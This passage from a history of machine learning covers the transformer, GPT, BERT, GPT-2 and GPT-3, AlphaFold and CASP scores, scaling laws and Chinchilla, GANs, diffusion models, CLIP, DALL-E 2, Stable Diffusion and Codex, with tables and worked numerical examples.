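| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Convolutional system | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| Several recurrent systems combined | 26.3 | 41.2 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Several convolutional systems combined | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
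| Transformer, 65 million parameters | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, 213 million parameters | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The German result is more impressive than the French one. The smaller transformer trained in 12 hours on eight graphics chips and beat every earlier system, including the combined ones, with about a third of the compute used by the least demanding of them. The larger one trained for three and a half days and scored about a point higher, but it used as much compute as Google's recurrent system and more than twice as much as the convolutional one. In French, the smaller transformer did worse than the older systems. The larger one scored 41.8 in the paper's abstract and results table, but 41.0 in its text. Either score beats the earlier single systems with less than a quarter of their compute, but 41.0 would fall just short of the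 combined ones.

### GPT, BERT and GPT-2

Training a translation model requires pairs of matching sentences, which are scarcer than ordinary text. In 2018 two groups pretrained transformers on ordinary text and then adapted them to other tasks. The pretraining methods of 2006 had trained one layer at a time, but these groups trained the whole network at once.

*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, introduced OpenAI's first generative pre-trained transformer, which became known as GPT. The researchers trained the decoder half of the transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned all its parameters on labelled examples of each task, adding little more than one output layer. To classify whether one sentence followed from another, for example, they gave the network both sentences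 as a single text with a marker between them.

GPT set records on 9 of 12 tasks. The best accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short story rose from 77.6% to 86.5%. GPT's average score over eight tasks was 74.7, compared with 59.9 for the same network without pretraining and 69.1 for a pretrained LSTM. Pretraining therefore mattered more than using a transformer, although the LSTM had only one layer and a deeper one might have scored closer to GPT.

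Google's BERT followed in October 2018. A network that predicts the next token can use only the words to the left, which is a handicap for understanding a complete sentence. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, used the encoder half of the transformer, where every token can draw on both sides, and trained it to recover a random 15% of the tokens. They replaced 80% of these with a blank marker. Because the marker would never appear in real tasks, they replaced another 10% with random tokens and left the last 10% unchanged. They also trained the network to predict whether one passage directly followed another in the original text.

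The GLUE benchmark combines nine tests of English, such as recognising paraphrases, contradictions and ungrammatical sentences. GPT had raised the best score from 68.9 to 72.8, and BERT raised it to 80.5. To isolate the effect of size, Devlin and colleagues also trained a version of BERT about as large as GPT. Excluding one flawed test, GPT averaged 75.1, the smaller BERT 79.6 and the larger BERT 82.1, so size accounts for about 2.5 of the 7 points. The other 4.5 aren't all due to reading in both directions, because BERT also trained on four times as much text. A left-to-right version trained on BERT's own data, without the passage task, was 82.1% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 84.4% for BERT. On SQuAD, a test that asks for the words in a passage that answer a question, the score fell from 88.5 to 77.8, or to 84.9 with an extra recurrent layer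 that read in both directions.

A combination of several BERT networks scored 93.2 on SQuAD, above the listed human score of 91.2. On a second version of the test, where some questions have no answer in the passage, BERT scored 83.1, below the human score of 89.5.

For GPT-2, in February 2019, OpenAI returned to predicting the next token and made the network more than ten times larger. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained it on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and at least a few other users had approved of. They did no fine-tuning. Web pages happen to contain many examples of tasks, such as a French phrase followed by its English translation, so a model that predicts such pages well has to learn something about the tasks.

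| | GPT | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training task | Next token | Hidden tokens and consecutive passages | Next token |
| Largest version | 12 layers, 117 million parameters | 24 layers, 340 million | 48 layers, 1.5 billion |
| Text | Books, 0.8 billion words | Books and Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words | Web pages, 40 gigabytes |
| Adaptation to a task | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | A suitable piece of text to continue |
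| GLUE score | 72.8 | 80.5 | Not reported |

GPT-2 beat the previous best results on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. Perplexity fell from 99.8 to 8.6 on sentences whose last word depends on a long passage before it. GPT-2 was mostly poor at the tasks it had learned incidentally. It summarised news articles when the text ended in "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation that introduces a summary, but its summaries scored barely higher than three random sentences from the article. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. It scored 5 BLEU when translating English into French, slightly worse than word-by-word substitution using a dictionary, though the team had tried to remove all French pages from the training data.

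GPT-2 drew attention for its writing. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of the model's attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, and some stayed coherent for a page or more, although it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam, so it first published only a small version and then released larger ones in stages.

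### From translation to general use

In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues presented the transformer as a better way to turn one sequence into another. They tested it only on translation and parsing, which means working out a sentence's grammatical structure. On parsing it came close to the best system without much tuning. They planned to try images, audio and video later. In mid-2018 Radford and colleagues still listed its successes as translation, parsing and generating documents. Four months later Devlin and colleagues left out a full description of the design because its use "has become common".

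The experiments suggest why the transformer's usefulness beyond translation took time to become apparent. Most language tasks had far fewer labelled examples than translation, and in the GPT experiments a transformer without pretraining did worse on them than a pretrained LSTM. Anyone who trained the 2017 design from random weights on such a task might reasonably have concluded that it was unremarkable. Images posed a different problem, because a transformer compares every token with every other, which takes a lot of computation if each pixel is a token. A 224 by 224 image has about 50,000 pixels and therefore 2.5 billion pairs. The vision transformer uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels as tokens instead, which reduces the image to 196 tokens and about 38,000 pairs.

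At the end of 2017, someone listing the year's breakthroughs could easily have classed the transformer as an advance in machine translation, or left it out. In 2020, GPT-3 showed how much more next-word prediction could achieve with a larger network.

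## 2018 to 2022: Predicting the structure of proteins

Attention, the method central to the transformer, also proved useful outside language. In 2020 DeepMind used it in AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, often about as accurately as laboratory experiments can measure it.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Amino acids in a chain are called residues. Most chains fold into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein's surface.

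A protein's sequence is easy to read because it follows from the gene. Finding its structure, usually with X-rays or an electron microscope, takes months to years, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) reported 180 million known sequences and about 170,000 known structures. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reported that even for human proteins, decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the residues.

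The biochemist Christian Anfinsen argued in 1972 that a protein's amino acid sequence alone should determine its structure. But a program can't try every possible shape, since a typical protein has perhaps 10^300 of them, and simulating the forces between the atoms takes too much computation even for medium-sized proteins.

### A blind test and its score

In the early 1990s several prediction methods seemed to work well, but some researchers had tested them on proteins whose structures they already knew. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994 to prevent this. Every two years the organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have solved or are about to solve but haven't published. Teams usually have three weeks to submit their models. Independent assessors then compare the models with the laboratory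 structures without knowing which team made which. The 2020 round, CASP14, tested 215 methods from 97 groups.

The main score is the global distance test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the real one as closely as possible, then averages the percentages of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, somewhat less than the width of a carbon atom.

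Suppose a model places the ten residues of a tiny protein 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.5, 1.8, 2.5, 3.5, 5, 7 and 12 Å from their true positions. Three are within 1 Å, five within 2 Å, seven within 4 Å and nine within 8 Å, so the GDT score is (30 + 50 + 70 + 90)/4 = 60. If the last residue were off by 50 Å instead of 12, the score would still be 60, although the root-mean-square error would rise from 4.9 to 16.1 Å. A model that is mostly right therefore still gets credit under GDT when one part is badly misplaced.

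*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough guide to the scores. A score of about 20 is close to random, 50 means that the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly correct. Moult considers about 90 competitive with experiment. A score of 100 is very unlikely because the laboratory structures also contain errors.

### Clues from related proteins

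Related proteins in different species usually keep the same shape even when their sequences have drifted far apart. If two residues touch, a mutation in one may damage the protein unless a mutation in the other makes up for it. Over millions of years, such pairs tend to change together. In this invented example, the signs show whether a residue carries a positive or negative charge:

| Species | Position 3 | Position 6 | Position 9 |
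|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | − |
| B | + | − | − |
| C | − | + | + |
| D | − | − | + |

Positions 3 and 9 always have opposite charges, which attract, so they are probably in contact. Position 6 varies independently of both. Biologists call a table like this, with one row per related sequence, a multiple sequence alignment.

Real alignments are harder to interpret. If residue 3 touches residue 9 and residue 9 touches residue 20, residues 3 and 20 also tend to change together, even though they don't touch. From around 2010, statistical methods that considered all pairs at once became much better at separating direct links from indirect ones. Deep learning then improved on those methods. By CASP's count, the share of predicted contacts that were real rose from 27% for the best method in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018.

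The first AlphaFold, which DeepMind entered in 2018, predicted the distances between residues, not just which ones were in contact. A convolutional network used statistics from the alignment to give each pair of residues a probability for every range of distances. The team turned these probabilities into penalties. In a simplified version, if the network gives a pair a 60% chance of being 8 Å apart and a 10% chance of being 10 Å apart, the penalties are the negative logarithms, 0.5 and 2.3. Gradient descent then adjusted the protein's shape, rather than a network's weights, to reduce the total penalty.

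AlphaFold came first that year, but it had the best model for only about a third of the targets. Other leading groups were also using convolutional networks to predict distances, and Lupas and colleagues call AlphaFold's performance "more incremental than transformational".

### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind replaced the whole design for its 2020 system, AlphaFold 2. The 2018 network predicted distances, and a separate procedure built the structure from them. AlphaFold 2 uses a single network to predict the positions of the atoms from the alignment, so training can adjust every part of the network to improve the final structure.

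The process begins by searching large databases for related sequences. One of these databases, which the team helped assemble, covers 2.2 billion sequences. The search produces an alignment and, where possible, a few known structures of related proteins to use as templates.

The network then keeps two tables. The first represents the alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. The second, the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of residues, or 65,536 entries for a protein of 256 residues. Each entry is a list of numbers that comes to describe how the two residues are related in space.

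The two tables pass through 48 blocks, called Evoformer blocks, each of which uses each table to update the other. To update a pair, a block multiplies the entries for the two positions in each sequence and adds up the results, much like computing a correlation. With charges of +1 and −1, positions 3 and 9 in the example above give −4, while positions 3 and 6 give 0. The pair table influences which residues the attention in the alignment table draws on.

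The Evoformer also updates pairs in groups of three, because distances have to be consistent. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 11 Å apart. The network updates each pair using information from the other two sides of every triangle the pair belongs to, but this doesn't guarantee that the distances follow the rule exactly.

The structure module turns the result into a shape. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece with a position and an orientation, and all of the pieces start at the same point. Over several rounds, the module moves and rotates the pieces using attention that takes their current positions into account. The pieces don't have to stay joined as a chain during this process, so the network can correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. The main loss compares the predicted and true positions of the atoms relative to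 each residue's position and orientation. This trains the network to distinguish a protein from its mirror image, which comparing distances alone can't do.

Finally, the network feeds its output back in as input and runs again, a step that Jumper and colleagues call recycling. The network made four passes through 48 blocks, so they could follow a prediction through 192 stages. The predicted structure of one bacterial protein was close to its final shape within the first few blocks, while that of a difficult coronavirus protein, ORF8, kept changing until almost the end. The network also estimates the accuracy of its prediction for each residue.

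Because few protein structures were known, Jumper and colleagues used a first version of the network to predict about 350,000 more. They kept the confident predictions and used them for three quarters of the examples when training a new network from scratch. Like BERT, the network also learned to fill in hidden parts of its input, in this case residues in the alignment. Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips, which was modest for a leading system at the time.

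### The result in 2020

AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP14 was 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest targets, which have no detectable relatives among the known structures. The best models from other groups mostly scored below 60 on those targets. Excluding the worst-fitting 5% of residues in each protein, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. DeepMind announced a typical error of 1.6 Å, which apparently includes all residues.

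The organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), judged AlphaFold 2's models to be competitive with experiment for about two thirds of the 96 targets in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)—Round XIV*. Another group had a better model for only four targets. CASP ranks groups by adding up how far each scored above the average on each target. AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, scored 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

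The models were so good that one assessor, Lupas, wondered whether the anonymous group had cheated. But nobody could have known the structure of one protein, from a single-celled organism, because Lupas's laboratory had failed for almost ten years to work it out from X-ray data. The laboratory solved it easily with AlphaFold 2's model as a starting point. AlphaFold 2 was also accurate outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 Å on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close relative in the training data.

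### CASP scores from 2006 to 2020

Few benchmarks cover the whole period from 2006 to 2020, and fewer still have kept their answers hidden. Every round of CASP uses new proteins, so a system can't have seen the answers in training. The table combines several series of GDT scores:

| Year | All targets, best median | Hardest targets, best team's median | Hardest targets, best models from any team |
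|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 47 | | |
| 2002 | about 60 | | |
| 2006 to 2014 | about 60 | no sustained rise | |
| 2016 | | about 40 | 52.9 |
| 2018 | | just under 60 | 65.7 |
| 2020 | 92.4 | 87.0 | about 85 |

The early figures come from Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*, and the best team's figures for 2016 and 2018 come from AIhub's *alphafold advances protein folding research* (2020). The last column uses CASP's averages for 2016 and 2018, but its 2020 figure is the endpoint of the organisers' trend line.

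After 2002, progress nearly stopped for more than a decade. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction—Round VII* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) reported mainly small advances in the 2006 round, such as models that improved on the best single template. The best team's score on the hardest targets rose by nearly 20 points between 2016 and 2018 and by almost 30 between 2018 and 2020. Using the best model from any team, the gains were about 13 and 19 points. Progress accelerated by both measures, but the second makes the change look less abrupt and less tied to one company.

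Progress had also sped up before DeepMind took part. For proteins with known relatives, accuracy improved more between 2014 and 2016 than in the previous ten years. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who works on structure prediction, argued in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that the field's nearest equivalent to AlexNet's 2012 ImageNet victory was a 2016 paper by Jinbo Xu, which first showed what deep learning could do for proteins. AlQuraishi considered AlexNet's result incremental compared with AlphaFold 2. By 2020 several other groups had outperformed the 2018 AlphaFold, and automatic servers did about as well as the best entries from 2018.

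CASP has weaknesses as a measure of pace. The proteins differ from one round to the next, and the databases keep growing, so some of the improvement comes from data that earlier teams didn't have. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large collections of sequences from AlphaFold 2's search, its average score fell by 6.1 points, much less than its lead over other teams. Equal gains in GDT also may not represent equal improvements in accuracy. Going from 80 to 90 reduces the error from about 2.5 to 1.5 Å, whereas a ten-point gain near the bottom of the scale can correspond to a much larger change.

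### What AlphaFold 2 left unsolved

Moult declared the structure problem solved for single protein chains. Some critics replied that a solution should explain how proteins fold, or should work from one sequence without using related sequences. Lupas and colleagues dismiss these objections as semantics, but AlphaFold 2's reliance on related sequences limited it in practice. It was much less accurate on proteins with few known relatives, where the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences.

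AlphaFold 2 also predicted one fixed shape, although many proteins move or change shape when they bind to something. Most proteins work in complexes with others, and progress on predicting these complexes was small in 2020. One of AlphaFold 2's worst results was for a protein in a bacterial flagellum, a tail-like structure in which 52 copies of the protein interlock. The teams had to predict the shape of a single copy without being told how the copies fitted together.

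AlphaFold 2 was also poor at predicting the effects of mutations. Changing a single residue can stop a protein from folding, but it barely alters the alignment, so AlphaFold 2 usually predicts almost the same shape as for the unmutated protein. This limits its use for finding out whether a genetic variant causes disease.

AlphaFold 2 could predict the structure of a protein of 384 residues in about a minute on one graphics chip, and in July 2022 DeepMind released predicted structures for nearly all catalogued proteins. At CASP15 in 2022, methods built on AlphaFold 2 almost doubled the score for predicting where the parts of a protein complex touch.

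### AlphaFold 3 and later results

In May 2024 DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs introduced AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures that proteins form with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It relies less on the alignment and replaces the structure module with a network that starts from random atom positions and refines them step by step. That October, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

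*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports a modest gain over AlphaFold 2 at CASP16 in 2024. Scores for single proteins hardly changed from 2022, probably because most models already matched the laboratory structures to within experimental error. Large proteins accounted for most of the remaining low scores. AlphaFold 3 beat every participating team on small molecules bound to proteins, though the organisers had chosen fairly easy cases. Antibodies bound to their targets remained difficult because the two have not evolved together, so there are no correlated mutations to find. For RNA, deep learning was no better than older methods, and both did badly when no related structure was known. RNA has far fewer known structures to learn from than proteins do.

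CASP (2026) described these results as a "performance plateau" and devoted its seventeenth round to the harder problems, including antibodies, RNA and proteins that change shape. The conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the most promising structure. These rankings don't show whether accuracy has risen since 2024.

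*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) found that leading general-purpose coding agents predicted protein structures reasonably well when they could search sequence and structure databases. Without the databases, their accuracy dropped sharply, and they were barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts.

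## 2020 to 2022: Larger models, image generation and ChatGPT

Between 2020 and 2022, the largest language models grew from about 11 billion parameters to more than 500 billion, and much of their improvement came from scale rather than new designs. In the same period, diffusion models began producing realistic images from written descriptions. ChatGPT brought language models to a mass audience in November 2022, although most of the techniques behind it were already public.

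### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that the loss followed a power law. If a developer has plenty of data and chooses the best model size for the compute available,

L = (C₀/C)^0.050.

L is the average loss per token, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11% regardless of where it started. Kaplan and colleagues measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Their formula gives these values:

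| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss | Fall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | | 14.3 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.29 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 0.26 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 0.23 | 6.6 |

Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The scaling law is a straight line when plotted on logarithmic axes, which looks like steady progress, but each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by a smaller absolute amount than the last.

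The team found similar laws for the number of parameters and the amount of data. Doubling the parameters, for example, cut the loss by about 5%. The network's shape mattered much less. Making a network up to 40 times wider relative to its depth, with the same number of parameters, changed the loss by only a few per cent.

Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to end eventually, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can bring the loss to zero. Their formulas also contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and a trillion parameters, where one predicted a lower loss than another allowed for the amount of training data. They thought these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as local fits to data because different experiments give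 different slopes.

The argument for scale had another gap, because a lower loss means better prediction of the next token, and nobody knew how much that would help models do useful tasks.

### GPT-3

OpenAI tested this with GPT-3, a transformer much like GPT-2 but with 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes training it and seven smaller versions on 300 billion tokens each. Training the full model took about 3 × 10^23 operations, or 3,600 petaflop/s-days. The power law held over two more orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure.

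BERT needed fine-tuning on thousands of labelled examples for each task. With GPT-3, users could instead put a few examples in the prompt, the text that the model continues. A prompt might list several English words, each followed by its French translation, and end with an English word on its own. The most likely continuation is then that word's French translation. The model's parameters do not change, so the examples have no effect on the next prompt. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning, or few-shot learning when the prompt holds more than one example. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, which left room for 10 to 100 examples.

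How much the examples helped depended on the task:

| Task | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Trivia questions | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Questions people typed into Google | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |
| Choosing the right ending (HellaSwag) | 78.9% | 78.1% | 79.3% |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |

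GPT-2 had answered about 4% of the Google questions correctly. The symbol task is the best evidence that GPT-3 picks up something new from the prompt, because similar text is rare on the web and GPT-3 could seldom do the task without examples. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from the prompt or mostly recognises tasks from its training data.

GPT-3's advantage over smaller models was greatest in arithmetic. With examples in the prompt, it got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80% of three-digit additions and about 25% of four-digit ones. The next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of the two-digit problems right and under 10% of the rest. Memorisation doesn't explain much of this, since a search of the training data found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions. But the jump may look more sudden than it was, because an answer counted only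 if every digit was right. If a model's accuracy on each digit doubled from 46% to 93%, its accuracy on whole three-digit answers would rise eightfold, from 10% to 80%.

GPT-3 could do many different tasks, but it was not the best at most of them. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it could almost never spell a word backwards. A bug had left some test questions in the training data, although the team estimated this made little difference to most scores.

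### Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues had also calculated how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND operations. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must therefore be trained on less text. They estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to very large models such as GPT-3.

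DeepMind reached a different answer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. One of their three methods fixed the compute and varied the model size. The loss formed a valley, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest saw too little text. Another method fitted the formula

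L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, the second term is the cost of having too few parameters and the third is the cost of too little data. All three methods gave nearly the same result: size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. Ten times the compute should therefore go into about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens.

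Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which developers lower gradually over a training run. Kaplan's group used a schedule of the same length for every model. A loss measured partway through such a run is too high because the learning rate hasn't come down yet, so short training looked worse than it was. This made small models trained for longer look better at small budgets, and the best model size therefore seemed to grow faster with budget than it really did. Many of the models Kaplan's group used were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

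By the new estimate, a model needs about 20 tokens per parameter. The leading models of the time had far fewer:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

DeepMind tested the prediction by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It beat Gopher in 51 of the subjects and did worse in four. It averaged 65.1% on 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, compared with 54.4% for Gopher.

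The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher is imperfect. Chinchilla also used a better version of gradient descent, and its training text, more than four times as long, was more likely to include the test questions. Only two models were compared at this scale. Still, Chinchilla did better on nearly every test with a quarter of Gopher's size and the same amount of training compute, and it took much less compute to run.

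The figure of 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the cost of training. A company that expects heavy use of a model can save money overall by training a smaller one on more tokens. In 2024 Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

### From adversarial networks to diffusion models

Generating an image is harder to score than predicting a word, because many different pictures are acceptable. The generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), gets round this by training a second network as the judge. A generator G turns random numbers z into an image. A discriminator D receives either a real image x or a generated one and estimates the probability that it is real. The two networks train on the same quantity,

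V = average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z))),

which the discriminator tries to raise and the generator tries to lower. If D gives real images 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, V is −0.11 − 0.22 = −0.33. If the generator improves until D can only guess, both probabilities are 0.5 and V is −1.39. In theory the game ends there, with generated images distributed exactly like the real ones.

Early in training, the discriminator gives the generator's images such a low probability of being real that the generator gets almost no gradient. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016), which trained a GAN to draw pictures from captions, describes the usual remedy, which is to have the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). When D, the probability the discriminator assigns, is 0.01, this makes the gradient 99 times as large. GANs remained difficult to train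 because the two networks have to improve at a similar pace, and a generator may fool the discriminator by producing only a few kinds of image.

Diffusion models, which date from 2015, have no discriminator. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, were the first to get high-quality images from them. Their method adds noise to a training image over 1,000 small steps until almost nothing of the image is left, and trains a network to undo the damage. A formula gives the result of any number of steps at once:

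x_t = √a_t × x₀ + √(1 − a_t) × ε.

Here x₀ is the original image, ε is random noise and a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. With the settings Ho and colleagues used, the image keeps 95% of its strength after 100 steps, 28% after 500 and less than 1% after 1,000.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a noise value of −0.5. After 500 steps of adding noise, its brightness is 0.28 × 0.8 + 0.96 × (−0.5) = −0.26. The network receives the whole noisy image and the step number, and predicts the noise. If it predicts −0.4 for this pixel, the squared error is 0.01. Training repeats this with random images, steps and noise. Because the added noise is known, this is an ordinary prediction task with a known right answer.

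To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards in small steps. It removes a little of the predicted noise, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise and runs the network again, 1,000 times in all. Removing all the noise at once would magnify small errors in the prediction. In the example, a prediction of −0.4 instead of −0.5 would give an original brightness of 0.46 instead of 0.8. Early steps set the broad layout and later ones fill in the detail.

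The usual measure of image quality, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, Ho and colleagues reached 3.17, against 3.26 for the best comparable GAN. A version of that GAN that used category labels scored 2.67. On larger pictures of bedrooms and churches, the diffusion model was only about as good as an older GAN, so in 2020 diffusion had caught up with GANs but had not clearly surpassed them. *Semantic Image Synthesis via Diffusion Models* (2022) credits Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI with showing in 2021 that diffusion could surpass GANs.

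Running a network 1,000 times per image is slow. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, changed the sampling procedure but not the training, and produced good images 10 to 50 times faster.

### CLIP, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

To draw what a caption describes, a model needs some link between words and pictures. OpenAI's CLIP learned one from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was inefficient because one picture can have many reasonable captions. Training it only to match captions to pictures was about twelve times as efficient.

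CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for a text. The networks are trained on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs, each giving about a billion possible pairings, to produce similar vectors for the true pairs and different ones for all the others. CLIP can then classify a photograph by comparing its vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". It matched the accuracy of a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images. An earlier attempt to classify ImageNet images by learning from web text instead had reached 11.5% accuracy.

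OpenAI's first DALL-E, in January 2021, was a transformer that predicted an image piece by piece after reading the caption. DALL-E 2, in April 2022, combined CLIP with diffusion. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, describe its stages:

1. CLIP turns the caption into a text vector.
2. A network called the prior uses diffusion to turn this into the vector of an image that would fit the caption.
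3. A diffusion model, the decoder, turns the image vector into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels.
4. Two more diffusion models enlarge it to 256 by 256 and then 1,024 by 1,024.

In a small version of the system, skipping the prior and giving the decoder the text vector directly worsened the FID from 7.99 to 16.55, even though CLIP already places matching texts and images close together.

The decoder also uses a technique called guidance. It predicts the noise with and without the description and exaggerates the difference. If it predicts −0.4 for a pixel with the description and −0.3 without it, threefold guidance gives −0.3 + 3 × (−0.1) = −0.6. Guidance makes the pictures more realistic but usually less varied.

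On a standard set of captions, DALL-E 2's FID was 10.4, compared with about 28 for the first DALL-E and 12.2 for GLIDE, OpenAI's 2021 diffusion model. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred DALL-E 2's images to GLIDE's 49% of the time for realism, 45% for matching the caption and 71% for variety. So most of the visible improvement over the first DALL-E had already come with GLIDE. DALL-E 2 was worse than GLIDE at putting a red cube on top of a blue one, and it garbled the words on signs. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that CLIP's vectors record which objects and colours are present but not which colour belongs to which object. Google's Imagen, also from 2022, used a large language model to process the caption instead, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026).

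Stable Diffusion made image generation by diffusion require much less computation. It builds on the method in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), which runs diffusion on a compressed version of the image. One network compresses a 512-by-512-pixel image from about 786,000 numbers to 16,000, diffusion runs on those numbers, and another network expands the result. Stable Diffusion processes the caption with CLIP's text network and uses attention to connect it to the image.

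Stability AI, a London company, released the code and trained weights for Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) wrote that the crucial difference from DALL-E 2 was that anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could download the model and run it at home.

### Code, written reasoning and mathematics

Programs are text, so a language model can learn to write them. In 2021 OpenAI made Codex by further training a 12-billion-parameter GPT model on public Python code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests, Codex solved 28.8% at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. With a hundred attempts per problem, Codex found at least one passing solution for about 70% of them. Codex powered the first version of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types.

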